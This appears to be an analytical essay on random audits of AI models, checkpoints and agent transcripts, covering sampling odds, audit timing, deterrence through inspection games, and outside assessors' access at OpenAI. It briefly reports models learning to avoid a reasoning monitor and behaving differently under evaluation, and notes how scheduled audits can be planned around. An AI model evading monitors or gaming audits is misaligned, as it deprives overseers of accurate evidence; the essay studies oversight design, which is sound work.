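AI developers have enough cases to use this method when they monitor agents at work. In October 2026, OpenAI explained that it gives a closer review to a random 5% of the activity that its first screen does not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. A count based on any such sample leaves out misbehaviour that the closer review also misses.

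The same audit rate would be almost useless for whole models. If a developer has ten unflagged models a year and audits each with a 5% probability, it has a 60% chance of auditing none of them. Even if it audited all ten and found nothing, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Auditing a few hundred models would give a useful bound, but no developer makes that many, and 490 full evaluations at $75,000 each would cost almost $37 million.

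A developer can instead audit randomly chosen checkpoints from a training run. If a behaviour appears at 20 of 100 checkpoints and then disappears, five random audits have a 68% chance of including at least one of the 20. This works well for behaviours that come and go, or that a model later learns to hide. For a capability that only grows during training, the developer should test the last checkpoint. Because checkpoints from one run have so much in common, a clean result is only weak evidence about the next run.

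Another option is to give every unflagged model a random part of the full evaluation. For example, the full evaluation might have 40 families of tasks, such as getting past a firewall or designing a DNA sequence, and each model might get four of them at random. If a model is dangerous in ten families, the audit has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If it is dangerous in only one, the chance is 10%. The audit costs perhaps a tenth as much as a full evaluation and finds broad failures of the indicator fairly reliably, but it mostly misses narrow ones.

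Developers can also choose a domain at random each quarter, for example from biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, and evaluate the latest model in that domain with full elicitation. If the draws are independent, a given domain has a 9% chance of going six quarters without an audit. Developers can avoid this by covering all three domains every three quarters in a random order.

### Random dates and fixed dates

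The timing of audits raises the same problem as the choice of domain. If a developer audits with probability p in each period, the average wait is 1/p periods, but the wait has no upper limit. With a one-in-four chance each month, the average wait is four months, with an 18% chance of waiting more than six months and a 3% chance of waiting more than a year.

Auditing on a fixed schedule every four months would cost the same and find most problems sooner. A model that crosses the critical level at the start of a randomly chosen month would be audited after 2.5 months on average, and never after more than four. Random timing is therefore the worse choice if nobody is trying to avoid the audit.

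Random audits work better than scheduled ones when somebody can plan around the date. A team that wants to use a risky model for three months without an audit can start the day after a scheduled one and be certain to avoid the next. If there is instead a one-in-four chance of an audit each month, the team would avoid one only 42% of the time.

A developer can get both benefits by combining random audits with a fixed backstop evaluation. Suppose it audits with a one-in-four chance each month, and always audits after five months without one. The average wait between audits falls to 3.3 months, and no wait exceeds six. This takes about 3.6 audits a year instead of three.

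### Audits as a deterrent

Audits can also discourage a company from hiding a problem. Game theorists study this in *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. If the company gains g by breaking the rule undetected and loses F if an audit catches it, breaking the rule doesn't pay when

p > g/(g + F)

where p is the chance of an audit. If avoiding a full evaluation would be worth $10 million to a company and the penalty is $90 million, an audit rate just above 10% is enough. If audits detect only half of violations, the rate has to be above 20%.

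It helps if the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. Otherwise the auditor will be tempted to save money by auditing less whenever the company seems to be behaving well, and the company will learn to exploit this. Without this commitment, the standard game-theoretic solution is for the company to break the rule just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. Raising the penalty then lets the auditor inspect less often but doesn't reduce violations.

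Taxpayers seem to respond to the risk of an audit. As IRS audit rates have fallen, people have misreported more on some lines of their returns, especially those that audits usually target.

But deterrence works only on someone who knows about the penalty and wants to avoid it. That includes a company, but not a team that sincerely believes its model is safe, because the team sees nothing to hide. It is doubtful that a language model can be deterred. It pays no fine, and if the developer turns audit results into a training penalty, the model may learn to avoid the auditors' notice, as OpenAI's models did with the monitor of their reasoning.

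Models that know about testing do not always behave better when they expect to be tested. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A developer should therefore base the number of transcripts it audits on how many misses it can tolerate, without counting on audits to deter bad behavior.

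### Who should run the audits

The people who built an indicator, or who want to release a model, benefit if an audit finds nothing, so an outsider should do the audit. The outsider needs a complete list of cases, control of the random draw, the full record of each case drawn, and permission to publish the number of misses.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may see materials including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task.

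METR's agreement with OpenAI is the closest to what a random audit needs. As quoted by thezvi, it lets METR sample training episodes, test episodes and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. If it drew some episodes at random, it could estimate how sensitive the monitors were. Searching for the most suspicious episodes would probably find more failures, but METR couldn't use that search to estimate how many remained.

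The other agreements are less suitable. Transluce will get a large number of transcripts from past training and tests, but it says OpenAI decides whether to grant any access beyond the initial terms. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the developer chooses the pool, even in good faith, a random sample from it is evidence only about that pool.

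Other critics agree with thezvi that these terms fall short of the access Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, sees the terms as a quiet retreat from the promise. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

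Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't have the final say over what its assessors investigate, and points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

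In a random audit, access to Slack and staff is useful mostly for checking that the list of cases is complete. An auditor can't find an unrecorded training run in the logs, but an employee might mention it. Apollo's terms make such a tip hard to use. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

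Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often its most capable. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them. But the public could safely learn how many transcripts the auditors drew and how many misses they found.

An auditor also needs time to read. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment and reliability "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. At half an hour per transcript, three people could read about 290 in six days. Reading that many would be a poor way to reconstruct an attack. But if they drew the transcripts at random from those the monitor had not flagged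 and found no problems, they could conclude that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained one.

Developers have already let evaluators keep some things secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In an audit, the developer would similarly have to hand over the complete list of cases before learning which ones the auditor will draw. Transluce and OpenAI could include this requirement, along with the right to publish the number of misses, in the broader assessment they plan for early 2027.
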